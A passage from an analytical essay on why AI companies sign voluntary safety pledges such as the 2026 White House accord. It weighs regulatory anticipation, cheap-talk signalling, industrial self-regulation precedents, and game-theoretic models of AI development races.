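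Google, Meta and OpenAI, all Seoul signatories, opposed the California bill. Anthropic, another signatory, eventually judged that an amended version would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do.

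The industry gained a year and a softer law, which can be cited as evidence that companies sign to head off regulation, but Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 had little to do with voluntary pledges. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. SB 53 also turned a pledge into law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford, an AI policy writer and forecaster, described this as the usual course of events. He pointed out that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built binding rules on them. A company that wanted no law at all would therefore have reason to hesitate before signing, because keeping a pledge can show legislators that a requirement is workable.

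### Government leverage in 2026

By the time of the accord, the American government had shown AI companies that it could act against them without a new law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. PPC Land (2026) reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and that Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. The final order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

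Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the leading American developers to take part, if only to forestall more invasive regulation later, according to PPC Land's summary of his analysis. That motive is regulatory anticipation, although Ferren was predicting the companies' behaviour rather than reporting what they had told him.

Later that month the administration used export controls against Anthropic, forcing the company to remove public access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) counted the episode as part of an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called the action an implicit threat to all future frontier models and argued that if the government punishes companies that do not comply with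 a programme, the programme is "voluntary" in name only.

The government reportedly finished the details of the June order's review scheme in early August but did not publish them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed things outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the scheme covered. Five Democratic senators had already complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration's critics wrote most of these accounts, but PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that even some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

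Pressure of this kind differs from an expected law, which would apply to all six companies in the example and so let each leave the signing to the others. An order against one company's models hurts mainly that company. Suppose that refusing a presidential accord raises a company's own risk of an order costing 100 by 20 percentage points. Signing then costs 15 and avoids an expected loss of 20, however many others sign, so the company can't rely on the others' signatures to protect it.

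Anthropic had particular reason to think this way. In February the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and the company had to go to court to block the designation. Microsoft is harder to explain, because it also depends on federal contracts and permissions but didn't sign. It had agreed in May to let the government assess its models before release, which may have earned it some goodwill, but Google and xAI had made the same agreement and still signed the accord.

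### Signing under an administration that opposed new rules

The obvious objection is that Trump did not want to regulate. On the day of the accord, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. If the president was going to resist a law anyway, the companies had little to gain by heading one off.

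One reply is that Congress was working on legislation without him. According to Gold's September report, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were preparing a safety bill with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader. Her sources called it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna had proposed certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Even a small chance of those proposals becoming law could give an AI company reason to do a good deal of safety work.

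The people present when the accord was made also fit this reply. Mike Johnson, with whom Zuckerberg reportedly first discussed the idea, has great influence as Speaker over which bills the House votes on. An accord gave him and Trump something to point to if voters asked what Washington was doing about AI. In the terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator wanted to avoid legislation as much as the firms did.

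Companies also have to think beyond one president. State laws were already in force, and Trump's successor may be keener on regulation. More immediately, the administration opposed rules but still intervened company by company, which Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described as creating major uncertainty.

These replies make the explanation possible, but they also make it hard to refute. If a hostile legislature, a friendly president's impulses and an unknown successor all count as threats, a company could sign on almost any date and seem to be heading off regulation. Segerson and Miceli's result offers a stricter test, since it implies that pledges should become more demanding as the threat grows. The New Delhi commitments pass this test because they required very little and came when there was no obvious threat of a strict law. The accord also passes, since it added outside auditors and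 board oversight at a time of high alarm, but the Seoul commitments fit less well.

### Companies that ask for a law

Some signatories have asked Congress to regulate them, which does not fit well with the explanation that they signed to avoid regulation. In early June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, in which it argued that the world needed more than voluntary commitments. It cited the White House commitments and the EU code among the foundations the government should build on. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

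The blueprint's provisions, which Khan (2026) reviewed one by one in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, make this less surprising. The government would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed a deadline. Independent auditors would check developers every year, and developers would have no blanket protection from liability for severe harm. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warned that if Congress overrode state laws first, they could disappear years before the federal evaluations were ready to replace them.

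A company can support a mild law because it expects a strict one. Suppose a strict law would cost it 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, while a mild law would cost it 30 and permanently rule out the strict one. Asking for the mild law then swaps an expected cost of 60 for a certain cost of 30. This is the "shaping" form of anticipation. A federal law that replaced many state laws would be especially attractive to a company that sells in all of those states.

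That reasoning fits almost any request short of the strictest law on offer, so it should not be applied automatically. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That power could be very expensive for a company whose business depends on releasing frontier models. The proposal is therefore hard to see as an attempt to avoid strict regulation, even if Anthropic expected to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

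Anthropic's later draft bill looks more like the mild law in the example. In October Politico published a confidential text that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. An outsider can't tell from the text whether Anthropic had concluded that only a weaker bill could pass or was less keen on a strong one when it came to drafting it.

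Reactions to the accord also differed. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and treated the job as more or less done. A company that signs to prevent a law should sound like Sacks, while Amodei's reaction fits both a company that hopes for a law and one that hopes to write it.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

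Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ mainly in how much they would require before a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

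The accord did not stop members of Congress from proposing strict laws. The proposals before Congress two months later were tougher than what the companies had asked for in at least one respect, because they left stronger state laws in place. We don't know whether the accord made any of these proposals less likely to pass, since two months is a short time in Congress and bills on most subjects fail even when there is no voluntary pledge.

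### The European carmakers' pledge of 1998

In an older case, from the 1990s, the EU was considering legislation to cut carbon dioxide emissions from cars. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers followed with the same target for 2009. The European Commission accepted the offer and said it would consider legislation if the industry fell short.

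The case met the conditions in the economists' models. The threat of a law was real, though any law would have needed the support of governments with large car industries. The carmakers could choose the cheapest ways of cutting emissions, and their promise was easy to check because every new car model went through a standard emissions test.

Emissions fell at a good pace for some years, partly because more buyers chose diesel. Progress then slowed as cars became heavier and more powerful. The average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams per kilometre in 2008, down about 17% from roughly 186 in 1995. The European manufacturers as a group missed their target.

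The Commission had expected this and announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law. The EU adopted the law in April 2009. The law set a target of 130 grams for the average new car, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 grams for 2020. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and faced a fine for every gram above that target, multiplied by the number of cars it sold.

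Individual targets dealt with a weakness in the 1998 pledge, which set an average for the whole association. A maker of heavy cars could hope that the makers of small ones would bring the average down. The free-riding firm in Dawson and Segerson's example has the same hope, and the other firm makes up the whole shortfall, but the other carmakers did not do this.

Between 1995 and 2008 the average fell by about 2.5 grams a year. From 2008 to 2015, as the law approached and then took effect, it fell by almost 5 grams a year, to just under 120. This comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect, because fuel prices and the recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and the gap between laboratory results and emissions on the road widened over those years.

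The carmakers' pledge failed to prevent a law but was fairly effective at delaying one. Almost fourteen years passed between the pledge and the first year in which the law's targets applied. The delay was probably worth it to the carmakers, even if they had to make some real reductions in emissions. An AI pledge could be useful to its signatories with a much shorter delay, since two years can cover several generations of models. The Commission also had an annual figure for how far the carmakers were from 140 grams. Congress has no comparable figure for the accord, so it would find it much harder to decide that the companies had been given enough of a chance.

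## Signing as cheap talk

Outsiders might not notice for a long time if a signatory of the 2026 accord neglected the "robust internal controls" it promised, whereas a car's emissions are easy to measure. Critics of the AI pledges suspect that companies sign for this reason, since they gain some goodwill without having to change what they do.

### What makes talk cheap

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as communication that is costless to send, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be verified by the listener. A job applicant who says she is hard-working is engaging in cheap talk, but one who says she has a law degree isn't, because the employer can ring the university. Farrell studied talk between rival companies, but the definition also covers what a company tells the public.

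The AI pledges vary in how well they meet these conditions, even within a single text. Anyone could check online whether a Seoul signatory had published its safety framework on time, so that promise was not cheap talk in Farrell's sense. The promise to hold back dangerous models came close to cheap talk, because outsiders can rarely check a company's own risk measurements.

Cheap talk can be true, so it differs from lying. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, also separates lying from deception. Whether a statement is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of its words, while deception depends on how the audience interprets them. A company that promises controls it doesn't intend to build is lying, even if nobody believes it. A company that already has the controls is telling the truth when it promises them, but it may still deceive people who think its signature means something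 has changed.

A costly signal reveals a company's character because a company of a different character would lose too much by sending it. Suppose a company lets hostile outside experts test its new model and publish whatever they find. A careful company risks little because it expects a good report, while a careless one expects an embarrassing report and perhaps a delayed launch. Agreeing to the test is informative only because the careless company has more to lose. A large donation to safety research costs both companies the same, so it mainly shows that the donor has money.

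*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models, in which lying carries no direct penalty, with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Most public pledges fall between these extremes, because breaking one usually harms the company in some way. The practical question is whether that harm is large enough to deter careless promises.

### How diverging interests make words vague

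A statement can carry information even when it takes no effort or sacrifice to make. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and a listener who must then make a decision that affects them both. In the model, the message can tell the listener less as their interests diverge, because the speaker becomes vaguer and reports only a range that contains the truth.

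In an invented example, a company knows how careful it is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public considers every score equally likely. The public wants to give the company as much freedom as its score deserves, but the company always wants 10 points more. Exact reports can't work, because a company that scored 50 would report 60, and the public would learn to discount such reports.

However, two rough reports, "below 30" and "above 30", can still be credible. The public responds to each with the average of its range, 15 or 65. A company that scores 20 would like 30 points of freedom. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so it reports the lower range truthfully. A company that scores exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both, so the dividing line falls there. If the company wanted only 2 extra points, it could use as many as five ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, the public could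 learn nothing from its reports.

The example assumes that a careless company doesn't want unlimited freedom. If it does, it wants the same response from the public whatever the truth is. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory that such a speaker's messages can't inform anyone. Economists call this babbling. The public ignores the company's words, so the company has no reason to choose them truthfully, and the public is therefore right to ignore them.

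AI companies' interests probably diverge from the public's more on some subjects than on others. The companies have good reason to warn customers about tasks their models do badly, since a customer who relies on a model too much may later sue or leave. Their interests diverge much more from the public's on whether to delay a profitable launch. The Paris Call fits this pattern, since its promise to disclose known risks is firm and its support for independent evaluation is hedged.

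Vague wording in a joint pledge doesn't prove that each signer wanted to be vague. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a single speaker chooses how much to reveal, but a joint pledge has to suit rivals who disagree, as the accord did. A company willing to promise something precise on its own may therefore sign something vague.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticised economists for assuming either that communication generally leads to good outcomes or that cheap talk is never credible. To dismiss a pledge as cheap talk, a critic therefore also has to show that the company's interests differ from the public's on the point in question.

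### Why careful and careless companies both sign

Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and half are careless, and the public can't tell which are which. Signing a pledge earns any company goodwill worth 20. A careful company already does what the pledge asks, so it signs. A careless company would have to spend 40 to keep the pledge, but nobody checks, so it signs, ignores the pledge and gains 20.

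Careful and careless companies have now all signed, so the public can't use a signature to tell them apart. Economists call this pooling. Someone who thought a company had a 50% chance of being careful should still think so after seeing its signature.

Checks can separate careful companies from careless ones. If a company that breaks its word has a 0.5 chance of being caught and penalized 60, its expected penalty is 30. This exceeds the 20 that a careless company gains by signing, so it refuses. Only careful companies sign, and the public can raise its estimate of the probability that a signatory is careful from one half to one.

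But a refusal may attract attention too. If the careless company would lose 15 by being the only one to refuse, it does better to sign and break the pledge, which loses it 10. It therefore signs again, and the public's estimate falls back to one half. The table shows these cases and adds one with stronger checks and a larger loss from refusing.

| Situation | Refuse | Sign and break | Sign and keep | What the careless company does |
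|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 20 | −20 | Signs and breaks the pledge |
| 0.5 chance of detection, penalty of 60 | 0 | −10 | −20 | Refuses |
| The same, and refusing costs 15 | −15 | −10 | −20 | Signs and breaks the pledge |
| 0.8 chance of detection, penalty of 60, and refusing costs 25 | −25 | −28 | −20 | Signs and keeps the pledge |

In the last case, a signature still doesn't show which companies are careful by nature, but the careless ones now do the safety work. Pressure to sign can therefore do good when checks are strong, but when they are weak, it mostly leads careless companies to sign so that they look careful. A White House lunch with a published list of signatories creates this pressure, at least for well-known companies.

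The fixed 20 of goodwill in the example is a simplification. If everyone understood that an unchecked signature meant nothing, signing should earn no goodwill. Some may survive because not everyone works this out. Officials may also reward companies for signing because they want an agreement to announce, whatever they think of its text.

Microsoft and Amazon each had someone at the lunch but didn't sign, which complicates the cheap-talk explanation. If signing had no downside and earned any goodwill, they should have signed. But their decision counts against the explanation only if they expected the accord to bind them. They may have thought it would earn them too little to be worth a lawyer's time.

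### The charge against the AI pledges

Critics who call the pledges cheap talk argue that breaking a pledge carries no penalty, that the terms are too loose to break, and that the companies promise what they already do.

After the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety argued in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that companies could violate such commitments "without serious repercussions" and that pressure for profit could weaken even sincere ones. It called for binding law instead.

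A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries commented on the article that this was too simple. Abandoning a promise makes a company look hypocritical to the public, to regulators and to its own employees. If it used the promise to advertise a product, it may be liable for deceptive advertising, and a listed company may be liable for misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it much easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them. The reader gave no examples, but each of these points is plausible.

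A public promise creates expectations that other people can hold the company to. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing can quote the company's own words to her manager. A journalist can report that the company broke its promise, which makes a much better story than reporting that it did less than some experts would like.

How well this works depends on how accurate the reporting is. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled developers who choose between safe and unsafe products and users who can follow the advice of a news outlet. Suppose each sale is worth 100 to a developer, safety costs 40, and all users follow an outlet that is right 80% of the time. A safe developer expects 80 in sales and keeps 40 after paying for safety, while an unsafe one expects 20. If the outlet is right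 only 60% of the time, the safe developer keeps 20 and the unsafe one 40. Safety is more profitable only if the outlet is right more than 70% of the time.

In the paper's simulations, safe development collapsed when reporting was too unreliable, or when either safety or good information cost too much. The paper also cites a 2024 Vox report that OpenAI's contracts had clauses preventing departing employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story appeared. Press scrutiny worked in that case, but such clauses can keep reporters from hearing about broken promises.

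Regulators and courts can also use a promise. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive practices. The testing and reporting that companies promised at the White House would also produce documents the agency could use as evidence. She added that voluntary disclosure avoids a legal obstacle. A court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements because it compelled their speech, and a law forcing AI companies to open up their models might fail for the same reason. But she accepted that companies have strong financial reasons to write flattering reports about themselves.

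All of this depends on knowing what a company promised, so loose wording is the more serious criticism. A court would struggle to rule that a company's internal controls were not "robust". Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, who considered the accord no substitute for legal liability and regulation.

Even so, some parts of the accord are easier to check than others. A journalist can ask a company for the name of its independent external auditor, and whether it has a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditor investigated thoroughly or the board acted on the reports. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", which could raise the chance of detecting violations if it had inspection rights.

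The complaint about existing practices is also well founded, since the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or, as Rugaber and colleagues add, had previously committed to them. Signing such a promise changes nothing immediately, but it may still matter two years later, when money is short or a rival is ahead and a manager proposes to cut the testing team. Because it signed, the company then has to explain a cut it could otherwise have made quietly, provided that somebody recorded what the team was doing at the time of signing.

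A pledge can also change what people expect of companies that never signed it. When several leading developers publish safety frameworks, a new developer without one has to explain why. Legislators can then require what most of the industry already accepts, as California did with SB 53. This is the best argument for a weak pledge, but the process is slow and depends on legislators acting. The reader who answered the Center for AI Safety worried that if critics call a promise meaningless as soon as companies make it, the companies have less reason to make the next one.

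### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, is one way to test these arguments. Barnett and King found that it helped protect the industry's shared reputation. The American government collects figures that can help show whether the programme's members also polluted less.

The programme resembled the AI pledges in several ways. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, much as each Seoul signatory set its own risk thresholds. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to verify the results. One of the trade association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

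King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then scored the plant by how far its releases were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known, or dirtier than others in their line of business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. This result is inconclusive, since it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That was largely because few companies joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed that membership had sped up improvement.

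The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the companies outside it, which would mean it had more effect on those companies than on the ones that had made commitments.

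They also describe how such a programme can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common programme makes the companies look alike, which is known as pooling. A court could hold a company to its promise, but membership can also serve as a kind of insurance, because after an accident the company can argue that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent.

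Comparing members with non-members can make a helpful programme look harmful if companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join the programme without directly affecting the plant they were studying. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their paper, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey could make the company more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. But that pressure would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable, and it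 works only if the plants don't affect each other in other ways, for example by sharing a new method of cutting pollution.

On average, plants whose owners took part released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants fell by an average of 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of decline. The earlier version showed an increase in only some of its calculations, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Neither version showed that the programme reduced pollution on average. Joining may have relieved the pressure on companies, as King and Lenox had suggested, and led them to make less effort.

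A companion study by the same economists reached a very different result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and estimated that taking part reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

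The programme reduced accidents, so it must have changed behaviour. The two studies don't test why their results differ, but the likeliest reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This fits Crawford and Sobel's argument about shared interests. AI companies likewise have their own reasons to prevent a failure that would embarrass them in front of customers, but much weaker reasons to hold back a profitable model because of a danger that may never materialise.

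Other research on voluntary pollution programmes is just as divided, with some economists finding them quite effective and others finding them useless or worse (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that the chemical industry eventually decided self-assessment wasn't enough and, in 2005, made outside certification compulsory for every participant.

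### Early and late joiners of a climate programme

American power companies made a similar promise in the 1990s. The Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases, and the industry hoped to show that it could cut emissions without a law. It set up the Climate Challenge programme with the Department of Energy. Each company chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported on its own progress. It faced no penalty for missing its goal and could leave at any time.

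In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) followed 132 large power companies that could join a voluntary environmental agreement. Sixty-two joined at a ceremony in March 1995 attended by Vice President Al Gore, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The researchers first estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or not at all, given its size, political surroundings and other characteristics. They then used those estimates to explain how much carbon dioxide each company emitted per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

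The early joiners achieved a relative emissions reduction of 14.1%. For all participants, the figure was only 1.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the late joiners did no better than companies that had stayed out. An observer could therefore infer almost nothing about a company's emissions from the fact that it had signed without also knowing when it had signed.

The early joiners were under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, they spent more dealing with regulators, and they were more often among the largest sellers in their state. They had also invested more in pollution controls before the programme began. The late joiners had invested less than even the companies that never joined.

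One reason to join late was to avoid the embarrassment of staying out. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly for failing to take part. This embarrassment is the harm a company suffers by refusing in the example above, and a company could avoid it by signing, with no penalty for breaking the promise. A late joiner could also assume that the programme didn't need its contribution, because in October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already committed to almost half of the total cuts that the United States had pledged internationally.

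The companies that did the work had reasons to tolerate those that didn't. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the active companies needed high participation to keep the programme credible, and that leaving in protest might have ended the programme and deprived them of their best argument against a law.

These results give mild encouragement about the first companies to sign an AI pledge, which are usually the best known and most closely watched. The White House commitments of 2023 also had early and late signatories. But the power companies at the 1995 ceremony had spent more than a year negotiating the programme, and many had been paying for pollution controls before it existed. The companies that signed the 2026 accord had seen a draft for at most five days, and a company only had to attend a lunch to be among the first signatories.

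## Signing to assure one another

One explanation is that rivals sign together so that each has grounds to believe the others will take more care. A company that spends an extra month testing a model while its rivals launch theirs loses customers, and the less tested models reach the public anyway. If they all take the extra month, none of them falls behind, so a company that wants to be careful has a reason to want its rivals to sign too.

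This works only if each company would prefer to be careful once it is confident enough that the others will be too. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game.

### How trust can change a decision

Suppose two companies must each choose between careful and fast development without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one company earns, in invented units.

| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
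|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

Two competing companies both do best if both are careful, perhaps because customers then trust the technology and nobody has an accident. A company that is careful alone loses the market and earns nothing.

If the company thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being careful, it can expect to earn 2 on average by being careful and 2.5 by going fast. It therefore goes fast, although it would prefer that both companies were careful. If it puts the chance at 80%, it can expect 3.2 by being careful and 2.8 by going fast, so it is careful. The average payoffs are equal when the chance is two-thirds. A signing that raises the company's estimate from 50% to 80% therefore changes its choice, even if nobody can punish a broken promise.

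The rival makes the same calculation, so it helps to sign publicly and at the same time. If company A expects company B to doubt A's intentions, A should expect B to go fast, and will then go fast itself. When executives from both companies sign the same page in front of cameras, each knows that the other has seen both promises.

Now suppose that a company that goes fast while its rival is careful earns 5 instead of 3. Each company then earns more by going fast, whether its rival is careful (5 rather than 4) or fast (2 rather than 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company goes fast whatever it believes about the other, so both earn 2 whether or not they sign.

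A penalty for breaking the pledge can change this if it is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, in fines or lost goodwill, speed earns 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one. This makes the situation an assurance game again, and care is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If the penalty is above 2, care is better whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1 and 2 can therefore be enough, but only if the companies trust each other to some extent.

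Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. Suppose six companies sign, and one fast company is enough to ruin the market for the careful ones. If a signatory gives each of the other five an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 33%. For that chance to reach two-thirds, the signatory would have to give each of them about a 92% chance.

### Why a fast company would also promise care

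In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection that applies to the first version of the game, in which trust seemed to be enough. A company that plans to go fast earns 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival is fast, so it will promise to be careful if that helps make its rival careful. A company that plans to be careful makes the same promise. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

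This is pooling again, and it undermines the rise from 50% to 80% in the example. Suppose half of all companies mean to be careful and all of those sign. A signature then raises the estimated chance that the signer means to be careful to 80% only if companies that mean to go fast sign a quarter of the time. If they always sign, the estimate stays at 50% and both companies go fast.

Farrell found Aumann's objection compelling when a company chooses its action before sending its message. He was less sure that it applied when a company promises first and decides later. If the company expects its rival to believe the promise, it does best to keep it, because it earns 4 if both are careful and 3 if it alone is fast.

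*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested the question in the laboratory. At the University of Manchester, 160 people played for money in pairs, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. In some sessions, both players first made non-binding announcements of what they intended to do. One game had the structure Aumann described. In a comparison game, a player who didn't cooperate earned the same whatever the partner did, so had nothing to gain from deceiving the partner.

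Charness ran a similar experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, but only one player in each pair sent a message, in writing. In the easiest version of his game, cooperating was the better choice if the partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, as in the example above. He also tried a prisoner's dilemma and a version in which senders chose their action before writing the message.

| Experiment | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
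|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, comparison game | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's game | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's game, message first | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, Aumann's game, action first | 16% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | – | 2% |

The Manchester results mostly support Aumann. Players who announced they would cooperate did so 45% of the time in his game and 87% of the time in the comparison game. In Barcelona, senders who promised to cooperate before choosing kept their word about 94% of the time. Charness then used the Manchester payoffs with his own written messages, and both players cooperated in 84% of cases, so the payoffs don't explain the difference. The participants may have differed, or a single written promise may be easier to believe than two simultaneous messages on a screen.

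The result was much clearer in the prisoner's dilemma, where senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 and kept the promise 7 times. A promise can help people who want to cooperate but doubt each other, though it does very little when they would gain more by cheating.

A joint pledge resembles the Manchester experiment because everyone promises at once, and the Barcelona experiment because the promise is in writing. The order of events also matters. An AI company often has a launch schedule before its chief executive arrives at a summit, so it is more like the senders who had already chosen before sending their messages. In that version of the experiment, some groups cooperated almost throughout, and others soon stopped altogether.

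These were mostly students playing with strangers, and those in Barcelona earned about $10 each. Companies have far more at stake, but they also deal with the same rivals repeatedly and can learn from what those rivals did last time. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, players saw either a message from their partner or what the partner had done in the previous round. Both led to more cooperation than no information at all. A signatory can likewise judge how far to trust a rival by how well it kept its earlier pledges.

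### Models of an AI race

The two-company example leaves out the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability that depends on luck and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

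Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. A team with no enmity is just as happy for a rival to win, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose capability also ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Each team's level of precautions is then 1 divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with full enmity choose precautions of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. But if two teams have half that enmity, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

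Trust alone would not make the two hostile teams safe. Even a team certain that its rival would take full precautions would do best to cut its own to about 0.8, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 67%. The model is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A signing ceremony could help if it made rivals care less about who wins, but recording their promises would not be enough.

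"Racing to the Precipice" also found, surprisingly, that information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams know both teams' capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team takes only the precautions its lead allows. Pledges to share information therefore carry a risk. A company may build trust by telling a rival how well it tests its models, but a rival that learns how close behind it is may hurry to catch up.

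*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a later model of a race, one that allows for promises and punishment. A company can follow safety precautions at every step, which costs money, or skip them and move faster. The winner takes a large prize, but a company that skipped precautions may have a disaster and lose everything it gained.

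In the paper's main example, skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below one-third, two companies earn more when both skip precautions than when both take them. Between one-third and about 78%, they would earn more if both took precautions, but companies that copy whoever is doing best tend to end up skipping them. Above about 78%, such companies tend to end up taking precautions without any help.

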